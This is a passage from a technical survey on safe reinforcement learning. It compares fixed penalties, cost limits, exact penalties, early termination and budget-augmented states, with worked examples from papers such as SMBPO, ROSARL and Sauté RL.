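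### When a finite penalty is exact

A fixed penalty is exact if the best feasible policy is the only one that maximises the penalised return. In the room with the hazard, a penalty of 1 per hazard step is exact for d = 0, because the detour has a higher penalised return than any alternative. No fixed penalty is exact for d = 1.5, where the best policy takes each route half the time. At a penalty λ of about 0.18, both routes have the same penalised return, so this policy is not the only one that maximises it. At any other λ, one route has a higher penalised return than the mix.

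Fixed penalties can work better outside reinforcement learning. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that when the objective and constraints are convex, a penalty equal to the optimal multiplier makes the constrained solution also solve the penalised problem. If the objective is strictly convex, meaning that it curves everywhere, this solution is the only one. A CMDP is convex but not strictly so, because return and cost are both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. The penalised problem can therefore have more than one solution.

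The designer can avoid the ties by penalising only the excess over the limit:

J_r − λ·max(0, J_c − d)

Subtracting λ from the return for each unit of cost over the limit gives the same best policies as the constrained problem if λ is larger than the optimal multiplier λ*. Because the duality gap is zero, each unit over the limit can add at most λ* to the best feasible return, which is less than the penalty. In the two-state example with λ = 2, staying left with probability 2/3 scores 0.5, always staying left scores 0.25, and always moving right scores 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

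Optimisation researchers call this an exact penalty. It depends on the average cost over many episodes, so the agent can't receive it step by step like an ordinary reward. It also includes d, so a method that uses it is a constrained method with a fixed weight, much like IP3O.

The argument also fails if the duality gap is not zero. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers the case where designers are unsure how the environment behaves and want the limit to hold in the worst case. It gives an example in which the gap is positive and becomes zero only when the uncertainty is removed.

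Squaring the excess makes training smoother because the penalty has no kink at the limit, but a finite weight leaves a small violation. In the two-state example, a weight of β on the squared excess leads to a cost of 1/(2β), or 0.01 when β is 50. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) proves that training with a squared penalty can bring the final policy as close as the designer likes to both being optimal and meeting the limit. The closest earlier guarantee covered only an average over all the policies in a training run, so one policy's caution could offset another's violations. The new proof is for agents that try to explore as evenly as possible in tasks with finitely many states, and it does not directly cover a robot pursuing a goal. It still shows that a constrained method can have strong guarantees without an adjustable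 multiplier.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) builds the limit into the reward. The agent's state includes its accumulated cost, and the reward penalises any episode that goes over the limit. Above a certain finite penalty, every optimal policy keeps the average cost within the limit, but it can be more cautious than the limit requires. With d = 1.5 in the example room, every trip through the hazard has a cost of 3 and incurs the penalty, so with a large enough penalty the agent would always take the detour. Its return would be 8.51, compared with 8.78 for the policy that mixes the two routes.

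### Goals that no reward can express

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly when Sutton's hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories of what the agent sees and does. A reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are standard in the theory of rational choice, and the fifth concerns how preferences relate across time.

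Cost limits can violate the independence axiom, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B must still prefer A when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome C. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the average safety score must be at least 0. The histories LL and RL each have a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1, while RR has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 1. Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. A is better because it meets this requirement, with an average safety score of 0, and B does not. Now mix each of them half and half with RR. Both mixtures meet the requirement, but the one containing B is now better because its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the one containing A.

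This result could count against rewards or against limits on average cost. If a designer thinks every step in a hazard does the same harm, it is odd to tolerate more such steps because other episodes went well. A fixed penalty per step fits that view better than a limit does. But the reversal is reasonable when there is a real budget, such as a factory's annual cap on emissions, because a clean month leaves room to emit more later.

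Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies in the same order as the original goal, not just to have the same best policy. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to distinguish between imperfect ones. They prove that when a goal combines several rewards, a single reward can reproduce its ranking only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. A goal with a threshold is not equivalent to such a sum except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the threshold.

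The result is much weaker if the reward only has to make the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. In the example room, the designer could reward the robot for each step along the detour. But to write that reward, the designer must already know the safe route, which the robot was supposed to find.

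*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of goals, which includes cost limits and visiting all states as evenly as possible. For some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies. The reward in the title changes during training. After each round, a second algorithm sets a new reward based on what the agent did, much as a Lagrangian method updates λ. The average behaviour over all rounds then approaches the optimum. Wolf and colleagues object that such averages are of little practical use, because there is generally no sound way to average the parameters of neural-network policies.

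### Why Ray and colleagues prefer limits

Ray and colleagues object to penalties mainly on practical grounds. A designer may know that a robot can be allowed 25 hazard steps per episode, but has no formula for calculating the correct λ from that number before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if λ is too small and may fail to learn anything if it is too large.

The bound above partly answers this objection. If the designer knows the range of returns and the lowest possible cost, the bound gives a λ that is large enough, at least for a perfectly trained agent. But this λ can be much larger than necessary, which is Ray and colleagues' other concern.

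Ray and colleagues also argue that a fixed trade-off does not address safety during training, even if the best policy under it is safe. This is true, but many constrained methods have the same problem. A Lagrangian method that starts with λ at 0 does not penalize cost in its first update, whereas a fixed penalty applies from the start. Ray and colleagues say constraints solve the problem when the algorithm also satisfies them while it explores, but the version of CPO they tested often failed to do so.

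Their third argument is that beyond some point, lowering the cost further usually doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. A cost limit can mark that point, whereas a fixed penalty makes the agent keep giving up return for reductions in cost that nobody needs. This makes sense for wear on a robot's joints but is less convincing for collisions with people, where avoiding each one matters and a limit above zero gives the agent no reason to avoid the last few.

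### The 2025 case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues extend the case to deep learning in general, arguing that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They exempt penalties that apply only to violations, such as the exact penalty above, and accept ordinary penalties for preferences the designer is willing to trade off.

Their first objection is that the right penalty may not exist. They give the example of minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below 0.5. The solution is x ≈ 0.52. Replacing the limit with a penalty on sin(x) never gives this answer. A penalty weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is stricter than necessary. At exactly 1, those two points tie, and both score better than the true solution.

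This is worse than in Szepesvári's example, where the solution at least tied for best. Here the trade-off curve bends so that the points between its ends score worse than the ends. In a CMDP, an agent that can mix policies at random can straighten out such a bend, but a neural network that cannot represent the mixture may be unable to.

An adjustable multiplier does not automatically solve the problem either. Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain Lagrangian method fails to converge on this problem. Their own method reached the solution at every limit they tested, but only with a large proportional term like the one in PID control.

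They also argue that penalties are time-consuming to tune, and support this with two experiments. In one, a network that classifies handwritten digits could keep at most 50% of its weights active. Finding a penalty that brought it within one percentage point of 50% took seven training runs. But meeting the limit was easier than this suggests. A penalty of 1, one of the first two they tried, left only 25.3% of the weights active, with a training accuracy of 99.97%. The other five runs brought the network closer to the limit, but raised training accuracy only to 99.99%.

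The second experiment is stronger evidence. A small classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalties between 0 and 100, and none gave exactly 70%. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%. The other six exceeded 70%, and the best of them had an accuracy of 74%. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrangian method, 15 reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%.

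The multiplier in those runs settled at 1.83, between two of the penalties on the list, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a penalty that worked. They argue that a wide range of step sizes leads to the right answer, while only a single penalty may do so. Neither experiment involves reinforcement learning, where cost estimates are noisier and the policy changes the data it learns from.

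Advocates of constraints also object that lowering a penalty may look like routine tuning, even though it relaxes the safety requirement. Raising a cost limit is a visible change, and anyone can check whether a model meets the stated limit. This accountability is a good reason to state a limit, but it doesn't determine how to train the agent. A team could publish a limit of 25, train with a fixed penalty and reject any policy whose measured cost exceeds 25.

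Ramirez and colleagues list five counterarguments to their position. They largely accept that a penalty may describe the problem better when there is no clear threshold. Another counterargument is that penalties fit easily into standard training software. They reply that Lagrangian methods do too, and that these methods added about 5% to the running time in one of their tests and under 2% in the other. Some practitioners find a moderately tuned penalty good enough, but Ramirez and colleagues answer that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. To the objection that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, they respond that penalties offer no better protection.

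The hardest objection for Ramirez and colleagues to answer is that constrained problems are difficult to solve. Estimates of the constraint are noisy, and training can oscillate or diverge. They reply that this calls for better constrained methods, since the penalised problem is just as noisy and only moves the difficulty into choosing λ. But a fixed penalty does remove one source of trouble, because the objective stays the same while the agent learns. Belouadah and colleagues, who work on reinforcement learning specifically, criticise both the lag in adjustable multipliers and badly tuned penalties, which lead to overcautious policies or persistent violations. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained methods often need careful tuning to work, and they call this the central problem for research on the optimisation side.

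## How large must a penalty be to keep an agent out of unsafe states?

A penalty is large enough if it outweighs any reward the agent can collect on the way to a violation. The required size depends on the range of the rewards, the discount factor, and how long the agent can keep collecting reward after a violation has become unavoidable. When an agent can avoid unsafe states, the bound R/λ from the last section shows only that a large penalty brings the cost close to zero. The proof behind SMBPO (Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization), the algorithm by Thomas and colleagues from the first section, gives a formula for a finite penalty at which the best policy never commits a violation.

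### Deriving the penalty

The designer supplies a test for violations, such as a robot having fallen over, but need not identify the irrecoverable states. Thomas and colleagues assume that there is a number H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions leads to a violation within H* steps. For the speeding car in the first section, H* is at most the number of steps the car needs to brake to a stop.

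They then make violations permanent. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step, whatever it does. Its discounted return from the moment of the violation is −C/(1 − γ).

Now compare two actions in a safe state. One is unsafe, meaning that it leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state. At best, the agent earns the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps and −C from then on, so its return is at most

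[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*] / (1 − γ)

The other action is safe, so the agent can go on avoiding violations for ever. Even if it earns only the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if this second amount is larger than the first, which is true when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

An agent that maximises the penalised return then never takes an unsafe action in a safe state.

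Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and H* is 10. The unsafe action can bring in at most about 9.6 points before the violation. With C at 0.106, the violation is worth −10.6 when it happens, or about −9.6 discounted back to the moment of choice, which cancels the gain. The required penalty rises steeply with H*:

| H* | C must exceed | Value of a violation when it happens |
|---|---|---|
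| 10 | 0.106 | −10.6 |
| 50 | 0.653 | −65.3 |
| 100 | 1.73 | −173 |
| 500 | 151 | −15,120 |

For comparison, the highest possible return in this task is 100. The penalty has to grow with H* because discounting shrinks a distant punishment, and the factor 1/γ^H* doubles about every 69 steps.

In their proof, Thomas and colleagues count H* from the irrecoverable state, but the action that leads there also takes a step, so the exponent should be H* + 1 rather than H*. Correcting this raises the first threshold from 0.106 to 0.117, which hardly matters in practice.

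### Why a finite penalty is enough

The proof depends on H*. If violations could come arbitrarily late, discounting could shrink the penalty to almost nothing when the agent chooses an action, and no finite C would be large enough for every case. With H* fixed, every unsafe action carries a certain minimum penalty, so the agent can't accept slightly more cost for slightly more return, as it could in the examples of the last section.

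*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar result for deterministic systems in general, where each action has only one possible outcome. It uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever. The paper proves that some finite penalty always makes the optimal behaviour both safe and as rewarding as any safe behaviour can be, and that any larger penalty does too.

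They describe the problem inside the viability kernel as essentially unconstrained. The penalty keeps the agent inside this set, where only the ordinary reward matters. This also explains why the agent does not need to randomise, whereas it did with a limit of 1.5 hazard steps.

Later methods reused the penalty argument. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) combines a terminal cost with a safety critic, a network that predicts the risk of a violation. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the argument to learning from recorded data, using H* to calculate how much to lower the predicted return of unsafe actions so that they rank below safe ones.

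### Planning with an imperfect model

To rank actions correctly, the agent has to predict which states they lead to. SMBPO learns a model of the robot's dynamics for this purpose, but the model will sometimes be wrong. The theory allows for errors by having the model predict a set of possible next states for each action. Thomas and colleagues call the model calibrated if this set always contains the true next state.

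The agent then judges each action by its worst predicted outcome:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r includes the penalty, s′ ranges over the predicted next states, and a′ is the agent's next action. The usual version, the Bellman equation, has no minimum because it uses the true next state. Thomas and colleagues call their version the Bellmin operator. Applying it repeatedly converges to a single set of values. If the model is calibrated, these values are never higher than the true ones, because the true next state is one of the predicted ones.

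This pessimism guarantees a safe choice if at least one action has a pessimistic value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more. With C above the threshold, the true value of any unsafe action is below r_min/(1 − γ), and its pessimistic value is no higher, so the action with the highest pessimistic value must be safe. With rewards between 0 and 1, r_min/(1 − γ) is 0.

Some states may have no such action. A model that predicts every state as a possible outcome of every action is calibrated, but it gives every action a negative value in this example, so the guarantee applies nowhere. Thomas and colleagues expect a milder form of this problem in states far from the agent's data, where a calibrated model would need very large sets of possible outcomes. They think the condition plausibly holds in states the agent has already visited, but they do not prove it.

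### What SMBPO does in practice

After each episode, SMBPO retrains an ensemble of neural networks that each predict a probability distribution over the next state. The networks are trained on the same data but start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce. SMBPO then recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards so far. It simulates ten steps ahead from recorded states, choosing one of the networks at random for each step. It trains the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated experience, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. Whenever a real or simulated step ends in an unsafe state, SMBPO gives that state a value of −C/(1 − γ).

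The agent can learn from falls in its imagined steps without actually falling. The designer's test works as well on an imagined fall as on a real one, provided that the model predicts the fall correctly. An agent without a model typically has to fall before it can learn to avoid falling.

The largest departure from the theory is that SMBPO trains on the ensemble's average prediction instead of its worst one. Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better and suspect that using the worst prediction was too cautious and hampered exploration.

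Suppose that an action earns 1 point, and three networks predict next states worth 40, 35 and −10.6, the last being a violation. The pessimistic value of the action is 1 + 0.99 × (−10.6) ≈ −9.5, while its average value is about 22.3. If a safe alternative is worth 20, the pessimistic agent takes the alternative and the averaging agent takes the risky action. The averaging agent would also choose the alternative if the penalty were large enough to make a violation worth less than −17.4, which requires raising C from 0.106 to about 0.174.

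The method also departs from the theorem's assumptions in less obvious ways. Nobody checks that the ensemble is calibrated. The ten-step horizon is a guess at H*, and a longer one gives prediction errors more time to build up. SAC rewards the policy for acting somewhat randomly, whereas the theorem assumes an agent that always takes the highest-value action. The proof therefore explains why the method might work but does not guarantee that the trained robot is safe.

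### When actions have uncertain results

Real robots slip and have noisy sensors, so the same action can have different outcomes. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to such cases. They call an action p-irrecoverable if the probability of an eventual violation is at least p even when the agent does its best to stay safe afterwards. Otherwise the action is p-safe. Instead of relying on H* alone, they assume that a p-irrecoverable action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next.

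Raising C now lowers the value of both kinds of action. For each unit of C, a p-irrecoverable action loses at least qγ^H/(1 − γ), because the violation comes within H steps with probability q or more. A p-safe action loses at most p/(1 − γ). The larger penalty is certain to favour the p-safe action only if qγ^H > p, in which case the main condition is

C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγ^H − p)

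Thomas and colleagues also remark that q can never be larger than p. Since γ^H is below 1, qγ^H would then always be smaller than p, and no penalty could meet the condition.

However, the remark is too strong. It holds if some action has a risk of exactly p, but not if p-irrecoverable actions are much riskier than p-safe ones. Suppose p is 0.01 and every p-irrecoverable action has at least a 90% chance of causing a violation within ten steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, qγ^H is 0.81 and C has to exceed 0.231, about twice the deterministic figure. The extension can therefore work where actions are either nearly harmless or nearly fatal, but it does not cover a robot whose risk of falling rises gradually with its speed.

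Even where a penalty works in a random system, it gives a weaker kind of safety. An action is p-safe if the agent could keep the risk of a violation below p from then on, but the agent may take another slightly risky action instead. If it takes a 0.9% risk at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation is about 60%. Thomas and colleagues left experiments on random systems for future work.

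### SMBPO on four simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each robot earned reward for moving forward, with a small deduction for effort. The cheetah violated safety if its head touched the ground, and the others did if they fell over. A violation ended the episode. The standard versions of the hopper, ant and humanoid tasks give a fixed "alive bonus" for every step before a fall. The researchers removed this bonus so that the reward would not already encourage safety.

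They ran every algorithm with five random seeds. Four of the rivals were safe-learning methods without a model:

- Recovery RL, which hands control to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger
- Lagrangian relaxation (LR), a standard Lagrangian method with a limit on risk
- SQRL, which does the same and also rejects actions that look too risky
- RCPO, with predicted risk as the cost

The main measure was return against total violations during training, and SMBPO clearly led on it, as the first section described.

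SMBPO had advantages besides the penalty. The competing methods predicted risk with a discount factor of 0.5 or 0.6, tuned from the options 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and used risk thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4. At those settings, even a certain fall crosses the threshold only when it is about three steps away or less, while SMBPO simulated ten steps ahead. Thomas and colleagues tuned the discount factor and threshold for Recovery RL and then reused them for the other three methods, which may not have suited those methods as well. However, they did adjust one further setting for each of the three on every robot.

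MBPO, the algorithm that SMBPO extends, is a fairer control because it has the same kind of model and learns its policy the same way, but with C set to 0. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO and had more violations, so the penalty reduced violations. In a separate test, the researchers fixed C by hand at several values. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the robots' returns rose more slowly.

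Other researchers have since tested how much of the advantage comes from the model. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) compared SMBPO and MBPO with five methods without a model, including CPO and two Lagrangian methods. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart, flying a quadrotor and steering two robots past hazards. All the methods with a model had fewer violations in training, even MBPO, which ignores safety. The paper attributes this to their efficient use of data. An agent that needs fewer real steps to learn a task has fewer chances to break the rules, so the total number of violations partly measures learning speed.

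The same paper introduces a model-based constrained method, DRPO, which had the fewest training violations on every task. This comparison is also uneven, because DRPO has a backup policy that overrides unsafe actions. Without that policy, DRPO had more training violations, and the trained agent sometimes broke the constraint. The paper's explanation is that DRPO multiplies λ by the predicted size of the violation and caps λ, so a tiny predicted violation gets only a tiny penalty. SMBPO avoids this problem because its penalty is the same for slight and severe violations.

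A model of the dynamics may not be necessary, though. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) proposes RPT, which learns to predict risk without one. On the same four kinds of robot, RPT did better than SMBPO on the hopper and humanoid and slightly worse on the ant and cheetah. Both methods earned much higher returns than LR and RCPO, with few violations.

### Learning the penalty from experience

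SMBPO's formula requires an estimate of H*. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this in *ROSARL* ("reward-only safe reinforcement learning") by having the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. Their method applies to tasks where actions may have random results and an episode ends when the agent reaches a safe goal or an unsafe state.

The Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy minimize the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards are. This minimum probability may still be well above zero if the environment is very noisy.

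Two properties of the environment determine how large the penalty may have to be. The diameter, D, is the longest time that a policy can take on average to finish an episode, counting only policies that are sure to finish. The controllability, which we can write as K, is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of an unsafe ending, leaving aside changes that make no difference at all. If 0 lies between r_min and r_max, a riskier policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min)D in task reward. It also raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least K. The gain cannot pay for the risk if

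penalty > (r_max − r_min) · D / K

With rewards between −1 and 0, a D of 20 and a K of 0.5, a penalty of just over 40 is enough. If K is 0.01, the figure rises to 2,000.

This is an upper limit on the penalty the agent needs, and the Minmax penalty itself may be smaller. Nangue Tasse and colleagues show that finding the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They therefore designed their practical algorithm to aim for the cautious end of the range.

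The later paper *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the penalty for an unsafe step as the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted for any state so far. If the highest value is 10 and the lowest is −2, the penalty is 12. If the agent then learns that a state beside a pool of lava is worth −8, the penalty rises to 18. The rule adds no settings to tune and works with any standard algorithm that estimates values. Although the penalty changes during training, the method is still unconstrained because the agent never compares its cost with a limit.

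ROSARL first tested the idea in a small grid world with lava. With small penalties, the agent still walked into the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the floor was more slippery, the agent learned a larger penalty and switched from a short route to a longer, safer one.

The team tested the method on a version of Safety Gym's goal task in which touching a hazard ends the episode. They added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in each update. The baselines were plain TRPO and two constrained methods, a Lagrangian version of TRPO and CPO, both with the cost limit set to 0. All three baselines earned high returns but often hit hazards. The agent with the learned penalty hit them far less often and still learned to reach the goal, although its returns were lower.

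The zero limit matters because an episode that ends at the first contact has a cost of at most 1, so Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 would never have an effect. The team also ran the competing methods with a limit of 25, but those runs cannot show whether constraints work.

Even with a limit of 0, the constrained methods may have been at a disadvantage because a small excess cost raises λ slowly. The excess cost is at most 1 here, compared with 20 or 35 in the earlier example. With a step size of 0.02 and a hazard contact in half of all episodes, λ would rise by only 0.01 per batch. Retuning the step size might have narrowed the gap.

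In the original task, where the robot can drive through hazards and carry on, the learned penalty still led to the fewest violations during training, but the agent struggled to do the task and avoid the hazards at the same time. The theory does not cover this task because entering an unsafe state does not end the episode.

### Unknown rewards and imperfect training

SMBPO estimates the range of rewards from what the agent has earned so far, so C can be too small early in training. If a slow robot has only seen rewards between 0 and 1, the formula with H* = 10 gives C = 0.106. When the robot learns to run and earns 5 points per step, C has to be at least 0.53. SMBPO raises C after the episode in which the higher reward first appears. A wrong guess at H* is harder to notice because it doesn't show up in the rewards. If the true H* is 50, a penalty calculated for 10 is about six times too small.

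The obvious remedy is to choose a penalty much larger than the formula requires, since this does not change the best policy in a deterministic system. Massiani and colleagues point out that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute anyway. Many designers guess at a value; *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, compares its method with SAC agents that lose either 1 or 1,000 points for each step outside the safe set.

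A larger penalty also leaves room for errors in training. When C is only just above the threshold, a safe action may be only slightly better than an unsafe one, and a small error in the predicted values can reverse their order. If C₀ is the threshold, the formula guarantees a gap of at least

γ^H*(C − C₀) / (1 − γ)

With H* = 10 and γ = 0.99, raising C from 0.106 by 0.11, which roughly doubles it, widens the guaranteed gap by 10 points. The agent would then still rank the actions correctly if each prediction were wrong by almost 5 points.

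However, the errors may grow with the penalty. A network that must predict values between −15,000 and 100 is likely to be less precise about the few points that separate good safe actions from mediocre ones. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make the problem numerically difficult and lead to poor exploration, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. An agent that has fallen a few times may learn to stand still before it discovers that it can walk safely. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* started its penalised quadrotor with a policy that could already follow a flight path, to avoid poor early exploration.

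None of these adjustments makes early training safe. The formula describes the best policy under the penalty, but SMBPO starts by collecting data with random actions. Until the model can predict falls, the size of C does not affect whether the robot falls.

### When the penalty makes an agent too cautious

In a deterministic system, a perfectly trained agent is never more cautious than it has to be to avoid every violation, but this isn't always true when outcomes are random. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and can either cross a slippery floor in 10 steps with a 1% chance of falling or take a 500-step detour with a 0.9% chance. The robot loses 490 more points on the detour and lowers its chance of falling by 0.1 percentage points, so it prefers the detour only if the penalty for falling is above 490,000 points. The Minmax penalty has to be at least that large, because by definition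 it makes the agent prefer even the smallest reduction in risk to any amount of task reward.

Few designers would want this for a robot that might scuff its casing, but some might want it for one that carries passengers. ROSARL acknowledges that its method treats all unsafe states as equally bad and produces very risk-averse policies. It suggests smaller penalties for less serious harm, which would bring back the problem of choosing the weights. A designer who can accept a 1% chance of falling could set that as a cost limit, and the robot could then take the short route.

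## Can ending the episode at a violation replace a cost limit?

Ending the episode at a violation, known as early termination, can replace a cost limit that applies to each episode separately. It is usually too strict to replace a limit on average cost, because it penalizes a high-cost episode even when low-cost episodes keep the average within the limit. SMBPO and ROSARL treat a single violation as the end of the task. Other methods let the agent use up a cost budget first, or end the episode only with some probability.

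### The early-terminated MDP

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turn a constrained problem with cost limit d into an ordinary one. They add the episode's running total cost, b, to the state. While b is at most d, the agent moves and earns rewards as usual. When b exceeds d, the agent receives a final reward, r_e, and enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where it earns nothing more.

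They prove that if r_e is low enough, the best policy in this new problem is also the best policy in the constrained one. A policy that stays within the limit never triggers termination, so it has the same return in both problems. A policy that exceeds the limit collects rewards until that point and then receives r_e. Lowering r_e therefore reduces the return of only the violating policies, until the best feasible policy has the highest return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, any r_e below −1,000 is certain to be low enough.

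A much milder value is often enough. In the example room with d = 0, even r_e = 0 works, because the straight route enters the hazard at step 5, before the robot has earned any reward. But a final reward of 0 can fail when ordinary rewards are negative. In Sun and colleagues' test mazes, the agent loses 0.1 points per step until it reaches the goal. An agent that wanders for all 32 steps loses 3.2 points, so with r_e = 0 it would score higher by stepping into lava and ending the episode early. They set r_e to −10, which makes stepping into lava worse than wandering.

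The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that each policy produces a single sequence of states and actions, so a policy's average cost equals its cost in every episode. With any randomness, the two can differ. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 30 in the rest. Its average cost is 3, well within a limit of 25, but early termination would cut off one episode in ten. With a very low r_e, the agent would prefer any policy that never exceeds 25, however little reward it collects.

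A random policy causes the same problem in a deterministic environment. In the example room with d = 1.5, termination rules out the best mixture of the two routes, just as a large penalty on over-limit episodes did. But the error is conservative, since a policy that never triggers termination also meets the average limit.

### Learning when mistakes end the episode

Early termination can make learning harder. An agent that starts in the middle of a maze and moves at random soon hits the lava and has to start again, so it mostly sees the area around its starting point. Sun and colleagues call this problem limited state visitation. The agent has to learn to act in distant parts of the maze from very little experience of them.

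To address this, Sun and colleagues add a context network to TD3, a standard algorithm that can learn from old data as well as new. The context network is a small neural network with memory that summarises the last few states, actions and rewards. Such networks come from meta-learning, where an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. Sun and colleagues treat each starting position as a different task, hoping that what the agent learns in one place will carry over to another.

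They tested this with the agent starting either at random positions or always in the centre. The context network helped greatly with the fixed start, where the agent's experience is most limited. The agent's current position contained all the information it needed for this task, so they attribute the gain to better generalisation rather than memory.

The full method also did well in the mazes. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

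| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination, TD3 with context network | 10 | 8 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 3 | 1 |
| TD3 | 2 | 2 |

These results do not isolate the effect of early termination. CPO and PPO learn only from data that the current policy has just collected, which puts them at a disadvantage in a short training run.

For tasks with a positive cost limit, Sun and colleagues mostly set the limit to zero and ended the episode at the first cost. This gave high returns with low costs on two Safety Gym tasks and a task where the agent collects apples while avoiding bombs. On one of the Safety Gym tasks, they also tried keeping the original limit and showing the agent its remaining budget and time. The zero limit, though stricter, led to a lower cost and a higher return. Because an episode that ends at its first violation cannot record a second, violation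 counts need care in such comparisons.

Ending the episode at the first violation fails when the agent has to use some of its cost budget. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that starts inside a ring of hazards and is allowed to cross it once. If the first contact ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do outside the ring.

Early termination can also speed up learning by reducing the useless experience the agent collects. Sun and colleagues trained a simulated hopper, walker and humanoid to move forward, with no bonus for staying upright. TD3, with or without the context network, learned the task when falling ended the episode but not when the robot could keep moving after a fall.

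They also argue for this saving theoretically. In a deterministic task with finitely many states, they conclude that early termination reduces the worst-case loss during learning by a factor of at least |S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1), where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of forbidden ones. With 100 states, 40 of them forbidden, the factor is about 1.6. However, the bound for the constrained problem comes from a case with a limit so loose that every policy meets it, while the saving comes from cases with forbidden states. The ratio therefore compares different tasks, so the experiments with falling robots are better evidence.

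### Making the remaining budget part of the state

A robot that has used 24 of its 25 permitted hazard steps should act differently from one that has used none. An ordinary policy cannot do this, because its inputs are only things like position and speed.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) gives a small example. At each step, an agent can stop or earn 1 point and continue, and its total must not exceed 1. If the limit applies only on average, the best ordinary policy continues with probability 1/(1 + γ), or about 50% when γ = 0.99. The agent then earns nothing in roughly half of its episodes and exceeds the limit in about a quarter. If the policy also depends on the total so far, the agent continues once and then stops, earning exactly 1 every time.

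Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, whose name is short for "safety augmented", build a method on this idea. The remaining budget, z, starts at d and changes at every step:

z ← (z − cost) / γ_c

Here γ_c is the discount factor for cost. Without discounting, γ_c is 1 and the rule is simple subtraction. The agent earns its normal reward while z is at least 0. After a violation, z is negative and the episode continues, but the agent receives −n at every step whatever it does, where n is a large number.

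The aim is to meet the limit with probability one. Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of success may not be good enough. They prove that in a deterministic environment with an infinite penalty, the best policy is the same as in the constrained problem. When outcomes are random, they prove under mild conditions that for any finite penalty n, some optimal policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget, so ordinary algorithms can search for it. As n grows, the best achievable value approaches the value under an infinite penalty, but the theorem gives no finite n that guarantees the limit is met.

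Sauté RL modifies the environment without changing the learning algorithm. Its code runs between the simulator and the agent, adding z to the state and replacing the reward when necessary. Sootla and colleagues used it with five algorithms, including PPO and SAC. They also varied the starting budget across training episodes so that one policy could learn to handle a range of limits.

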